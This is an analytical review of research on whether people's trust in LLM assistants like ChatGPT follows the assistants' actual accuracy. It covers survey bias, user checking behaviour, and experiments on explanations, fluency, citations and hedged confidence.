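Many surveys of ChatGPT users measure performance expectancy, a person's belief that a system will help them get things done. It is much the same as perceived usefulness, and it is often the best predictor of trust. This doesn't show that users notice how accurate an assistant is, because expectancy and trust are usually both opinions that the same person reports in one sitting.

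Suppose that people differ in how much they like ChatGPT, and that this liking accounts for half of the variation in their trust ratings and half of the variation in their expectancy ratings. Suppose that the two sets of ratings have nothing else in common. The correlation between them is then

r = √0.5 × √0.5 = 0.50

So a correlation as large as those in the newer meta-analyses could appear even if no respondent had ever checked an answer. Researchers call this common-method bias. The real relationship may not be zero, but we can't tell how much of the correlation reflects it.

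In *The Impact of Performance Expectancy, Workload, Risk, and Satisfaction on Trust*, Choudhury and Shamszare (2024) report every survey question, so readers can see how this might work in practice. In February and March 2023, they surveyed 607 US adults who used ChatGPT at least once a month. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). The table paraphrases the statements about trust and performance expectancy and adds what a respondent would need to know to answer each one well.

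| Statement about ChatGPT | Scale | Mean | What a respondent would need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is competent at giving the information I need | Trust | 3.20 | Whether its answers are right |
| Its information is consistent and dependable | Trust | 3.16 | Whether its answers stay right from one occasion to the next |
| It is transparent | Trust | 3.12 | How OpenAI built it and how it produces answers |
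| It is dependable and credible | Trust | 3.17 | Whether its answers are right |
| It will not harm or manipulate me | Trust | 3.10 | What follows from acting on its answers |
| It will be honest with me | Trust | 3.19 | Whether its answers distort or leave out anything |
| It protects my private information | Trust | 3.27 | What OpenAI does with conversations |
| It can help me achieve my goals | Expectancy | 3.24 | Their own progress |
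| It can reduce my workload | Expectancy | 3.22 | Their own time and effort |
| It improves my efficiency at work | Expectancy | 3.21 | Their own time and output |
| It helps me make informed, timely decisions | Expectancy | 3.26 | How fast it is, and whether its information is right |

None of the statements is about whether the respondent had ever checked an answer or caught a mistake. Two of the expectancy items are about time and effort, which users can judge fairly well without knowing whether the answers are right. An assistant that writes a plausible but wrong summary in ten seconds still reduces the workload of someone who never notices the error. The item about informed decisions is the most closely related to accuracy, but it is so similar to the trust item about competence at providing information that it would be hard to understand someone who agreed with one and disagreed with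 the other.

The averages differ by at most 0.17, although the statements are about very different things. The highest is for protecting private information, which ordinary users have almost no way to observe. Answers to the trust items also tended to rise and fall together. The loadings, which measure how closely each statement follows the whole scale (the maximum is 1), were nearly the same for competence (0.79), honesty (0.80) and privacy (0.78). People may have applied one overall impression of ChatGPT to every statement.

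Respondents weren't just agreeing with every statement, though, because an item about having to work hard to use ChatGPT averaged only 2.20. Similar averages alone would also not prove much, because a product can be moderately good in many respects.

Choudhury and Shamszare fitted a statistical model that predicts trust from performance expectancy, satisfaction, workload and a judgement of benefits against risks. Together these explained 64.6% of the variation in trust. Performance expectancy was by far the strongest predictor, with a standardised coefficient of 0.598, followed by satisfaction at 0.165. Each coefficient measures a predictor's association with trust while holding the other predictors constant.

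Every respondent rated the same version of ChatGPT, 3.5, so differences in their trust could not have come from some of them having a more accurate model. Accuracy might still have varied with what they used it for, since 36% mainly wanted information, 33% amusement and 22% help with problems. But the survey did not measure how well ChatGPT did at any of these. Researchers could grade a sample of each respondent's recent conversations and see whether those who had received better answers trusted it more.

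The survey also cannot show whether expectancy or trust came first, and either order is reasonable. In the model, expectancy leads to trust, but Choudhury and Shamszare at one point describe their hypothesis as expectations rising with trust.

The size of the coefficient also depends on which other factors the questionnaire measures, so a factor that strongly predicts trust in one survey may have no independent link to it in another. Li and Yu (2026), in *Unpacking the dual-path trust mechanism driving students' continuance intention toward campus GenAI*, surveyed university students about generative AI on campus. Their model predicted trust from performance expectancy (how useful students expected the AI to be), support for using the system, and the perceived quality of its information and service. Both kinds of quality were linked to trust, but expectancy had no independent link. Li and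 Yu suggest that the quality ratings already accounted for what expectancy would have explained.

Pooling the surveys does not remove the problem. When a study reported only a standardised coefficient β, Zhang and colleagues estimated the correlation with a standard formula:

r = 0.98β + 0.05 (for β of zero or more)

For the ChatGPT survey, this would give 0.98 × 0.598 + 0.05 ≈ 0.64. A coefficient of zero, as might occur in a model like Li and Yu's, would become 0.05. The average would then include one very strong and one very weak relationship, even if the plain correlations between expectancy and trust were similar in the two surveys.

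Including more studies makes an average more precise but doesn't remove a bias they share. Shared bias also limits what we can learn from more elaborate models. Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, combined 40 studies and found that usefulness and performance expectancy affect acceptance indirectly, through trust and attitudes. That order is plausible, but when people report all their opinions at the same time, a model can fit the data well even if it has the order wrong.

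The ChatGPT meta-analysis has a related problem. Santini and colleagues found that credibility was the strongest predictor of intention to use ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.600. They define credibility as how far people see the output as trustworthy and accurate, which is close to a definition of trust. They also suggest that accurate information, polished communication and references to sources can all create credibility. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether respondents who rate ChatGPT as credible are reacting to its accuracy or to surface cues.

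### The reasons Reddit users give

People also explain their trust unprompted. In *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025) analysed about 230,000 posts about generative AI from 39 Reddit communities, written between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2025. Five paid annotators read each of 2,690 posts and marked whether it expressed trust, distrust, both or neither. They also selected, from lists, what the trust was about and what it was based on. The researchers kept the 2,227 posts on which at least three annotators agreed, tested language models against those labels, and used the best ones to label the rest.

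Of all posts, 31% were classed as expressing trust, 26% distrust, 41% neither, and 1% both. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the labelling scored 0.84 for trust and 0.89 for distrust, but only 0.24 for posts that expressed both. Mixed feelings may therefore be more common than the 1% figure.

Competence, which the researchers define as working effectively, came up in about 95% of the posts that expressed trust. Familiarity and reliability were the next most common reasons, while good intentions and ethical principles came up much less often. Of the posts that expressed distrust, about 88% concerned unreliability, 66% incompetence, and 37% deception, a category that includes hallucinations.

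Familiarity's ranking is doubtful. The language models labelled more posts with familiarity than with reliability, but a majority of annotators saw familiarity in only 176 posts, compared with 611 for reliability. The researchers had chosen the models for how well they matched labels that even one annotator had applied, so the models probably applied labels liberally.

Personal experience of using AI was the main reason in most posts, whether they expressed trust or distrust. Among secondary reasons, general impressions of AI were more common for trust, and opinions of the companies responsible were more common for distrust. Few people mentioned friends, family or discussions on social media, although social influence correlated highly with trust in the questionnaires. This may be because people don't notice how much others influence them, or because those who post in AI communities have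 more experience of their own to draw on.

These posts appear to be the best evidence so far that users of language models base their trust on performance, because the writers describe their own experiences rather than answer a questionnaire. But the annotators' list had no category for fluency, tone or human-likeness, so the results can't show that these matter less than competence. One post that the researchers give as an example of trust praises ChatGPT for explaining technical subjects like an adviser to a medieval noble. The writer may well have found the explanations accurate, but the post is about their style.

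Software developers and business leaders expressed more trust than distrust in AI, while the general public and AI ethicists expressed more distrust. Ease of checking does not obviously explain this difference, because developers can run the code they receive, but business leaders often have no similar way to test what they get.

The failures in the researchers' examples of distrust are obvious. One writer complains that GPT-4 has become slow and keeps returning errors, and another that it no longer follows simple instructions. A patient whose answer left out a drug interaction would not have known to complain. In one of the few posts that expressed both trust and distrust, the writer asks whether most of ChatGPT's answers might be wrong without anyone noticing, because people are still so impressed by how quickly it replies.

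## How trust forms when answers cannot be checked

An error can lower a user's trust only if the user notices it. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, point out that much of the theory of trust in automation comes from settings with fairly stable feedback. Users of an assistant often have to seek out feedback, and several things must happen before an error lowers their trust.

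### From an answer to a change in trust

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, describes trust in a language model as a loop in which users rely on the system, evaluate it and adjust, much as drivers of automated cars do. With an assistant, evaluation is the step most likely to fail.

Suppose an assistant tells a patient that two drugs are safe together and leaves out an interaction. This lowers the patient's trust only if they check the answer, perhaps by asking a pharmacist, and learn about the interaction. They must also realise that the assistant left it out, and take the omission as evidence about the assistant and not just about that one answer. If any step fails, trust stays the same, or may even rise because the patient remembers another question that seemed to go well.

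Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, give several reasons why feedback is scarce outside the laboratory. People mostly ask assistants about things they don't already know, so they struggle to spot mistakes. The results of financial, dietary or career advice arrive late. A failed job application has many possible causes besides a poor cover letter. Some questions about history, politics or other people's motives never get a definite answer.

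### An illustration with made-up numbers

A simple model shows how much this matters. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from any experiment.

A Beta distribution is a standard way to represent an uncertain belief about a rate. Someone whose belief is Beta(8, 2) thinks as if they had already seen eight right answers and two wrong ones, so they expect the assistant to be right 8 / (8 + 2) = 80% of the time. Each answer they check adds one to the count of right or wrong answers. After n checked answers from an assistant whose accuracy is a, their belief will on average be

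(8 + n × a) / (10 + n)

After two checked answers, the user expects 82% accuracy from an assistant that is actually 90% accurate and 78% from one that is 70% accurate. After 50, the user expects 88% and 72%. Trust follows performance, but it takes dozens of checked answers to come close to the assistant's actual accuracy.

Now suppose that the user notices only a share s of the errors and counts every other answer as a success. The assistant then appears to be right at a rate of

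1 − s × (1 − a)

If s is 0.2, the two assistants look 98% and 94% accurate. A real difference of 20 percentage points has shrunk to four.

| What the user has seen | Belief about the 90% assistant | Belief about the 70% assistant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| 2 answers, all checked | 82% | 78% | 3 points |
| 50 answers, all checked | 88% | 72% | 17 points |
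| 50 answers, a fifth of errors noticed | 95% | 92% | 3 points |

Seeing 50 answers but missing most of their errors is no better for telling the two assistants apart than properly checking two answers. Experience also makes calibration worse, as the user of the weaker assistant goes from overestimating it by 10 points to overestimating it by 22. On average, this user notices three errors in 50 answers and the user of the stronger one notices one, so luck can easily hide the difference. About one in twenty users of the weaker assistant would notice no errors.

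The assumption that people count unchecked answers as successes may be too harsh. A more careful user might ignore any answer they hadn't checked. If they checked two of the 50 at random, their trust in the two assistants would end up at 82% and 78%. These levels are better calibrated but still differ by only three points.

The strength of the starting belief matters too. Someone who begins at Beta(80, 20) also expects 80%, but as firmly as if they had already checked 100 answers. After 50 more checked answers, they would expect 83% and 77%. Performance should therefore affect trust most among people who are still unsure. McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, similarly advise researchers who want to build trust in robots to improve performance where users don't know how reliable the robot will be, although only one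 of their two statistical models supports this.

### Experiments that reveal the right answers

Jones and colleagues directly tested whether feedback makes trust in a language model follow its performance. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, so that it was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. After each conversation, the students saw the correct answer. In the fifth, the model always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded whether the student switched to its answer.

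The second experiment was the same but without the feedback. In the third, the researchers assigned feedback at random and made persuasion harder by using the last conversation to argue against the correct answer each student had been most confident in. The table gives the percentage of students who switched.

| Experiment | Feedback | Model had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
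|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Third | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

When students got feedback, they clearly relied more on models that performed better. Without feedback, they were about as willing to follow a model that had been wrong four times in a row as one that had been right every time. In the third experiment, they were slightly more willing to follow the unreliable model, though chance could explain the difference. The performance claim therefore holds for a language model when students learn the correct answers, but this measure shows no sign of it without that feedback.

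The students who got no feedback did notice some of the errors. In the second experiment, they judged that the always-right model had made fewer mistakes than the other two. In their first conversation, 88% of those who disagreed with the model switched when it argued for a true answer, against 54% when it argued for a false one. But resisting a false answer did not make them warier later. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the model was unreliable. If so, only some of the errors that people notice change their trust.

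A fourth experiment used GPT-5 and adults from an online panel, all of whom got feedback. In the first conversation, before the model had any track record, 83% of those who disagreed with it switched to its answer. After four correct answers, 90% did, which was not a significant increase. After two correct and two incorrect answers, 55% did. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and that people lose it rather than gain it.

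This pattern can arise even if people aren't especially sensitive to failure, because someone whose expectations start high has little room to raise them. In the illustration, four right answers would raise the user's expectation only from 80% to 86%, while four wrong ones would lower it to 57%.

Some participants in the fourth experiment talked to another person instead of GPT-5. These human advisers were only slightly more persuasive when they had always been right (51%) than when they had been right half the time (45%). People may therefore give more weight to a language model's visible record than to a person's. But the human advisers often explained correct answers badly, which could have cancelled out the benefit of being right.

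These experiments exaggerate the contrast in some ways. No popular assistant is wrong every time, and the researchers had told this one to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie. Nobody paid the participants for accuracy, so they had little reason to be careful, and the feedback was immediate and certain. Two real assistants might differ in accuracy by a few percentage points, and a user could learn almost nothing from four answers about which was better, with or without feedback.

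Even good feedback didn't fully stop people from relying on inaccurate AI. In the first experiment, students rated the always-wrong model 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% of them still took its advice on the last question, which they had been unsure about. In another experiment, described in Fike and colleagues' review of six studies of AI advice under risk, people's reliance fell less than their stated trust after they saw the AI make errors. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning problems and an optional AI assistant, and used hidden prompts to make it right or wrong. In their first experiment, accuracy was 25 points higher than without AI when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. The faulty assistant still made people less accurate in another of their experiments, which added feedback and payment for each correct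 answer.

### Judging answers to problems that people cannot solve

Some participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues knew enough to resist a false claim. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tried to prevent this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges, and recruited people who had finished secondary school. These participants could follow an explanation but would rarely be able to solve the problem themselves.

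Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every judgement they got right, on top of three dollars for taking part. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

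- the answer alone
- the answer with the model's full reasoning
- the answer with a summary of that reasoning, which is closer to what most commercial assistants display
- the answer with an explanation, written afterwards, of why it was right
- the answer with arguments both for and against it

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

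| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

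The plainest result is in the top row. People who saw only the answer accepted 60% of the right ones and 54% of the wrong ones, so they could hardly tell the difference. They did reject 46% of the wrong answers, but they also rejected 40% of the right ones, so most of those rejections were probably guesses. If people reject by guesswork at the same rate whenever they notice nothing, the share of errors they really noticed is roughly

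s = (0.458 − 0.396) / (1 − 0.396) ≈ 0.10

This rough estimate suggests that the s of 0.2 in the illustration was not too pessimistic for problems beyond the user's ability.

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. By their own measure, false trust was highest when people saw no explanation. Full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong answers, which looks more like informing people than merely persuading them. One-sided explanations fit the conclusion a little better because they raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but the increase was still larger for right answers.

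Palod and colleagues recommend giving arguments on both sides, which led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer alone did. Summaries of the reasoning had the same effects, but smaller. Each acceptance rate is based on only about 100 judgements, so chance could produce differences of up to about 14 points. Two-sided arguments reduced acceptance of wrong answers by seven points compared with the answer alone. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a larger experiment, also with a model that was right half the time and no feedback. According to Palod and colleagues, explanations in that experiment made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. That result supports their conclusion more strongly than their own data do.

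More worryingly, participants accepted more answers but judged them less accurately when they found the full reasoning helpful. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found it helpful, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36%, and 67% of their judgements were correct.

False trust also depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the rates in the top row but the assistant was right 95% of the time, only 4.5% of accepted answers would be wrong. Users would be safer only because the assistant was more accurate, and they would be no better at spotting its errors or comparing it with another assistant.

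### How often people check

Unnoticed errors may be less of a problem in practice if people often check what assistants tell them, but checking can mean reading an answer over for tone or grammar. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 and asked them to describe in their own words whether they check. Of the 890 people who gave usable replies, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who always do, and 24% said they rarely or never do. Only 25% mentioned comparing answers with other sources. Another 11% said they check when something looks suspicious, which would miss errors that look fine.

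How much people report checking answers depends a good deal on how the question is worded. Survey respondents in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) ticked the kinds of output they always verify, and 68% chose factual content, 52% numbers and 48% work. Respondents in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) agreed only slightly, on average, that they often double-check answers, and 39% said that a high-stakes subject would prompt them to.

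Records of behaviour are more reliable than people's own accounts. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer, while a browser extension logged the pages they opened. The chatbot was right half the time. For every question, 82 people opened at least one ordinary web page, while 63 never opened one. Participants probably checked more than they would in daily life, because they knew that the extension was recording them and each question came with a web search button.

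People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open a web page to check an answer. Whether the answer was wrong had no detectable effect on whether people checked it, so checking was a habit that only some people had.

Checking did not reliably work either. Opening more web pages did not predict a correct final answer, although consulting another AI did. The researchers had picked questions on which online sources conflict, so this may not hold for easier ones. The share of errors people notice depends on both how many answers they check and how often a check exposes an error. Someone who checks half the answers, and catches the error in 40% of the wrong answers they check, notices 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of errors.

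A pilot in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much the second part can vary. In it, 21 people each reviewed three answers to everyday requests, such as finding a flat or planning a trip. One answer was correct, one broke a requirement stated in the request, and one contradicted the source it linked to. Six people spotted the broken requirement, which they could see by rereading the request, but only one spotted the factual error, which they could see only by opening the source. If users spotted 5% of errors (s = 0.05), the 90% and 70% accurate assistants in the illustration would look 99.5% and 98.5% accurate.

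In their main experiment, 143 of 180 participants said they always or often compare options and check details when they use AI. The assistant asked half the participants two questions about their preferences before answering. These participants spent less time reviewing the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones with errors, but their general trust in the assistant was no higher. So an interface can reduce checking and increase reliance without changing scores on a trust questionnaire.

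High trust may also be self-sustaining, because people who trust an assistant check less, so they notice fewer errors and have less reason to revise their opinion. The link that Yazan and colleagues found is only a correlation, and they measured trust after the task. But one respondent quoted by Kelley and colleagues describes moving from checking at first to trusting after long use. This change is sensible if the assistant is accurate, but it leaves the person unlikely to notice if the assistant is worse at some new kind of question or gets worse after an update.

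### Code, and questions in one's own field

Many users do get feedback, such as programmers who run the code an assistant has written. Respondents in *Verification Without Distrust* most often said they had become careful after mathematical errors and invented references, both of which are fairly easy to confirm. For tasks like these, an assistant is much more like the older machines, and trust should follow performance in much the same way.

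Running code is only a partial check. A script that calculates doses may run without crashing but round them wrongly. Suppose three-quarters of an assistant's coding errors cause a crash and the user misses the rest. The 90% and 70% assistants would then look 92.5% and 77.5% accurate, a gap of 15 points instead of the real 20. A programmer who also writes good tests would see a gap closer to 20.

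Repeated use in one's own field should have a similar effect. A pharmacist who asks about drugs every day will recognise many wrong answers without looking anything up, and 50 questions might take only a week or two. Palod and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Among people who saw only the answer, those who said they already knew the solution judged the answer correctly 80% of the time. Those who thought they might work it out and those who said they couldn't were both right about 47% of the time, no better than chance.

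People who feel knowledgeable can still be misled, though. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who were 90% confident in their own answer were about 17 percentage points harder to talk out of a true belief than into one. At 50% confidence, this difference almost vanished. But 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers about it.

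Few of these participants had real expertise, and the researchers did not test professionals on questions from their own field. A better test would have pharmacists and patients use assistants of differing accuracy for a few months, then check whether each group came to trust the more accurate ones more. The pharmacists probably would, at least for questions about drugs. But pharmacists may also ask an assistant about a mortgage or a rash, and they are then in much the same position as patients.

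## Fluency, length, stated confidence and citations

A patient who can't check an answer can still see how well it reads, how long it is, how sure it sounds and whether it lists sources. Some of these cues might help the patient judge whether the answer is right. For example, an assistant might sound less sure when it is more likely to be wrong, or add a link because it found a good source. But training might also lead an assistant to produce the same cues whether its answer is right or wrong. Several experiments have varied these cues while keeping the answer itself the same.

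### How well people can judge an ordinary answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's estimate of whether its answer is right with the estimate of a person reading that answer. The model's estimate comes from probabilities it calculates as it writes, which users don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used the probability the model gave to each option. For short-answer questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and used the probability it gave to "true".

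They tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on 350 multiple-choice questions each, from high-school to professional level, and a small version of GPT-4o on 336 trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 of the answers, with the model's default explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

The calibration gap is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's. To calculate the error, the researchers sorted the estimates into groups by stated confidence, compared average confidence with actual accuracy in each group, and weighted each group by its size:

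calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all estimates) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose someone is 90% confident in 70 answers, of which 60% are right, and 50% confident in another 30, of which 50% are right. Their calibration error is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.21.

The discrimination gap is about telling right answers from wrong ones. The measure is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one:

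AUC = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer got the higher estimate) / (all right–wrong pairs)

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A person can do well on one measure and badly on the other. GPT-3.5 got 55% of its questions right, so someone who rated every answer 55% likely to be correct would have had no calibration error but an AUC of 0.5, because their ratings would not have separated right answers from wrong ones. In Lee and See's terms, their trust would have had no resolution.

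| Answers from | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling the models' right answers from their wrong ones, although the models' internal probabilities separated the two fairly well. People's calibration error was also much higher than the models', mainly because people were overconfident in the case of the multiple-choice questions. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better calibrated on GPT-3.5's answers than those who didn't.

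The calibration gap partly reflects the choice of questions. The researchers spread them across the range of model confidence, so participants saw many more low-confidence answers than users normally would. Someone who expected the assistant to be right 80% of the time, because it usually is, would look badly overconfident in this study even if nothing in the answers had misled them. The discrimination gap is harder to explain by the choice of questions.

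These models are old, but people seem to have judged a newer one's answers about as badly. In Palod and colleagues' experiment with DeepSeek R1, people's decisions to accept or reject answers correspond to an AUC of 0.53 to about 0.60, depending on what they saw with the answer. The comparison is rough because the problems were harder, but it gives no sign that answers from a more capable model are easier to judge.

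### Length, explanations and fluency

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version had no explanation, only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence, in about nine words. The 179 participants were least confident in answers without an explanation and most confident in those with long explanations.

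The longer explanations didn't help participants judge whether the answers were right. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference. The researchers had varied length regardless of whether the answer was right, so length alone could not have indicated correctness. The content of the longer explanations could have, but people apparently didn't get much from it.

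The experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* measured reliance instead, as the share of people whose final answer matched the assistant's. 308 US adults answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They saw replies that the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and attributed to a fictional assistant called Theta. Replies came with or without an explanation of up to 180 words, and with or without three links to sources. Participants could open the links but not search the web.

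| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When shown only an answer, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong by themselves. Adding an explanation without sources increased agreement by 11 percentage points for right answers and about 5 for wrong ones.

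The content of an explanation can still indicate that an answer is wrong. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the explanations for right answers did. One gave the share of South Americans living in Brazil as more than two-thirds, but listed populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it didn't. The researchers didn't plant the contradictions, and three questions are too few to rule out other differences between the questions as the cause. Even 70% is high, given that the explanation itself contained evidence against the answer.

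Fluency, or how smoothly a text reads, is harder to isolate because most assistants always write fluently, and making an answer clumsier usually makes it less clear as well. The evidence is indirect. Palod and colleagues compared DeepSeek R1's full reasoning with one-sided arguments that a different model had written afterwards, which contained nothing about how R1 had reached its answers. Participants said that 83% of the arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% of the full reasoning. They apparently found a tidy justification more like an account of the model's thinking than the reasoning the model itself wrote.

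In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers to the same question. The better answer drew on relevant documents, and the other was one-sided or had no source documents behind it. Participants said they trusted the better answer more in only 84 of 300 comparisons. When they preferred the worse answer, their comments often said that it was clearer or more practical, or that it had more specific examples. These comments suggest that people can mistake readability for reliability, but they are participants' own explanations, not measured effects of a controlled change in style.

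### Stated confidence

People respond strongly to how sure an assistant says it is. In a simulated trivia task from *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% that began "I am certain it's". The task did not use real model answers, so the opening phrase probably influenced people more than it would in a full reply.

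The phrase "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence, scored 68%, higher than "I'm pretty sure it's". So people may take an answer without a hedge (a phrase that expresses doubt) as fairly confident, and a mild assurance may make them wonder why the assistant needed to mention its confidence.

Colour coding had a similar effect in a much larger experiment. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults AI-written search results from Google on nine public issues, such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Some versions highlighted text in orange where the model's confidence was low, and others also highlighted text in green where it was high. Both versions reduced trust compared with the same text without highlighting, but the reduction was smaller when green was included. The study measured trust by how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete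 and trustworthy people rated the results, not by whether they acted on them.

### When a hedge is informative

A hedge tells users something about an answer only if the assistant hedges more often when it is wrong than when it is right. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = share of wrong answers with a hedge / share of right answers with a hedge

A hedge multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong by this ratio. Suppose an assistant is wrong 10% of the time, so the odds are 1 to 9. If it hedges on 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, the ratio is 6. The odds after a hedge are then 6 to 9, a 40% chance that the answer is wrong. The table compares this assistant with two others that are equally accurate.

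| Hedges on wrong answers | Hedges on right answers | Likelihood ratio | Chance a hedged answer is wrong | Chance an unhedged answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 6 | 40% | 5% |
| 30% | 30% | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 30% | 1/3 | 4% | 13% |

Users of the top assistant should be wary of hedged answers, users of the middle one should ignore hedges, and users of the bottom one should be warier of answers that sound confident. The same test works for any surface cue, including length, links and technical vocabulary.

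All three assistants could use exactly the same words, so users could find out which kind they have only by learning the right answers to many questions, including some where the assistant hedged and some where it didn't. Users usually lack that feedback. A developer with a set of test questions could easily measure the ratio.

Steyvers and colleagues looked at what might happen if an assistant's wording followed its internal confidence. In their second experiment, each explanation said that the model was not sure, somewhat sure or sure, regardless of its actual confidence. Afterwards, they chose two cut-off points on the model's confidence scale and kept only the estimates for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For example, they kept an estimate if the explanation said "not sure" and the model's confidence was below the lower cut-off.

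Both gaps were smaller in this subset than with the default explanations. The evidence for better discrimination was strong for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and moderate for PaLM 2. People's calibration error generally remained higher than the model's.

But this was a simulation using existing data from participants who saw uninformative hedges. People who learned over time that an assistant's hedges were informative might respond to them more strongly or stop noticing them.

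Judging the assistant better also didn't help participants answer more accurately. On the multiple-choice questions, they answered after seeing the model's answer, and they were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. Few participants knew the subjects, so knowing that an answer was doubtful was of limited help in finding a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants who rejected the model's answer were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

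### Hedges placed at random

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 US adults answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Most also saw answers based on Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, which were right for four of the questions and wrong for the other four. One group saw these answers without hedges. In two other groups, half the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but..."). The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so a hedge was about as likely on a right answer as on a wrong one (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

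Even so, participants answered 73% of questions correctly when half the assistant's answers had first-person hedges, compared with 64% when none had hedges. Their agreement with the assistant fell from 81% to 75%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that chance could explain. People without an assistant answered 74% correctly, about the same as the first-person group, because this assistant was wrong so often.

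The table breaks down the share of questions that participants got right. This part of the analysis was exploratory.

| What participants saw | When the assistant was right | When the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Assistant that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
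| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Hedges placed at random can't show which answers are wrong, but they can prompt people to check. The first-person group reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. They could then use the search to judge whether the assistant was right. This group also did better on unhedged wrong answers than people who never saw a hedge (44% against 33%). Seeing hedges on some answers may have made them more careful with every answer, though the impersonal group showed no such effect.

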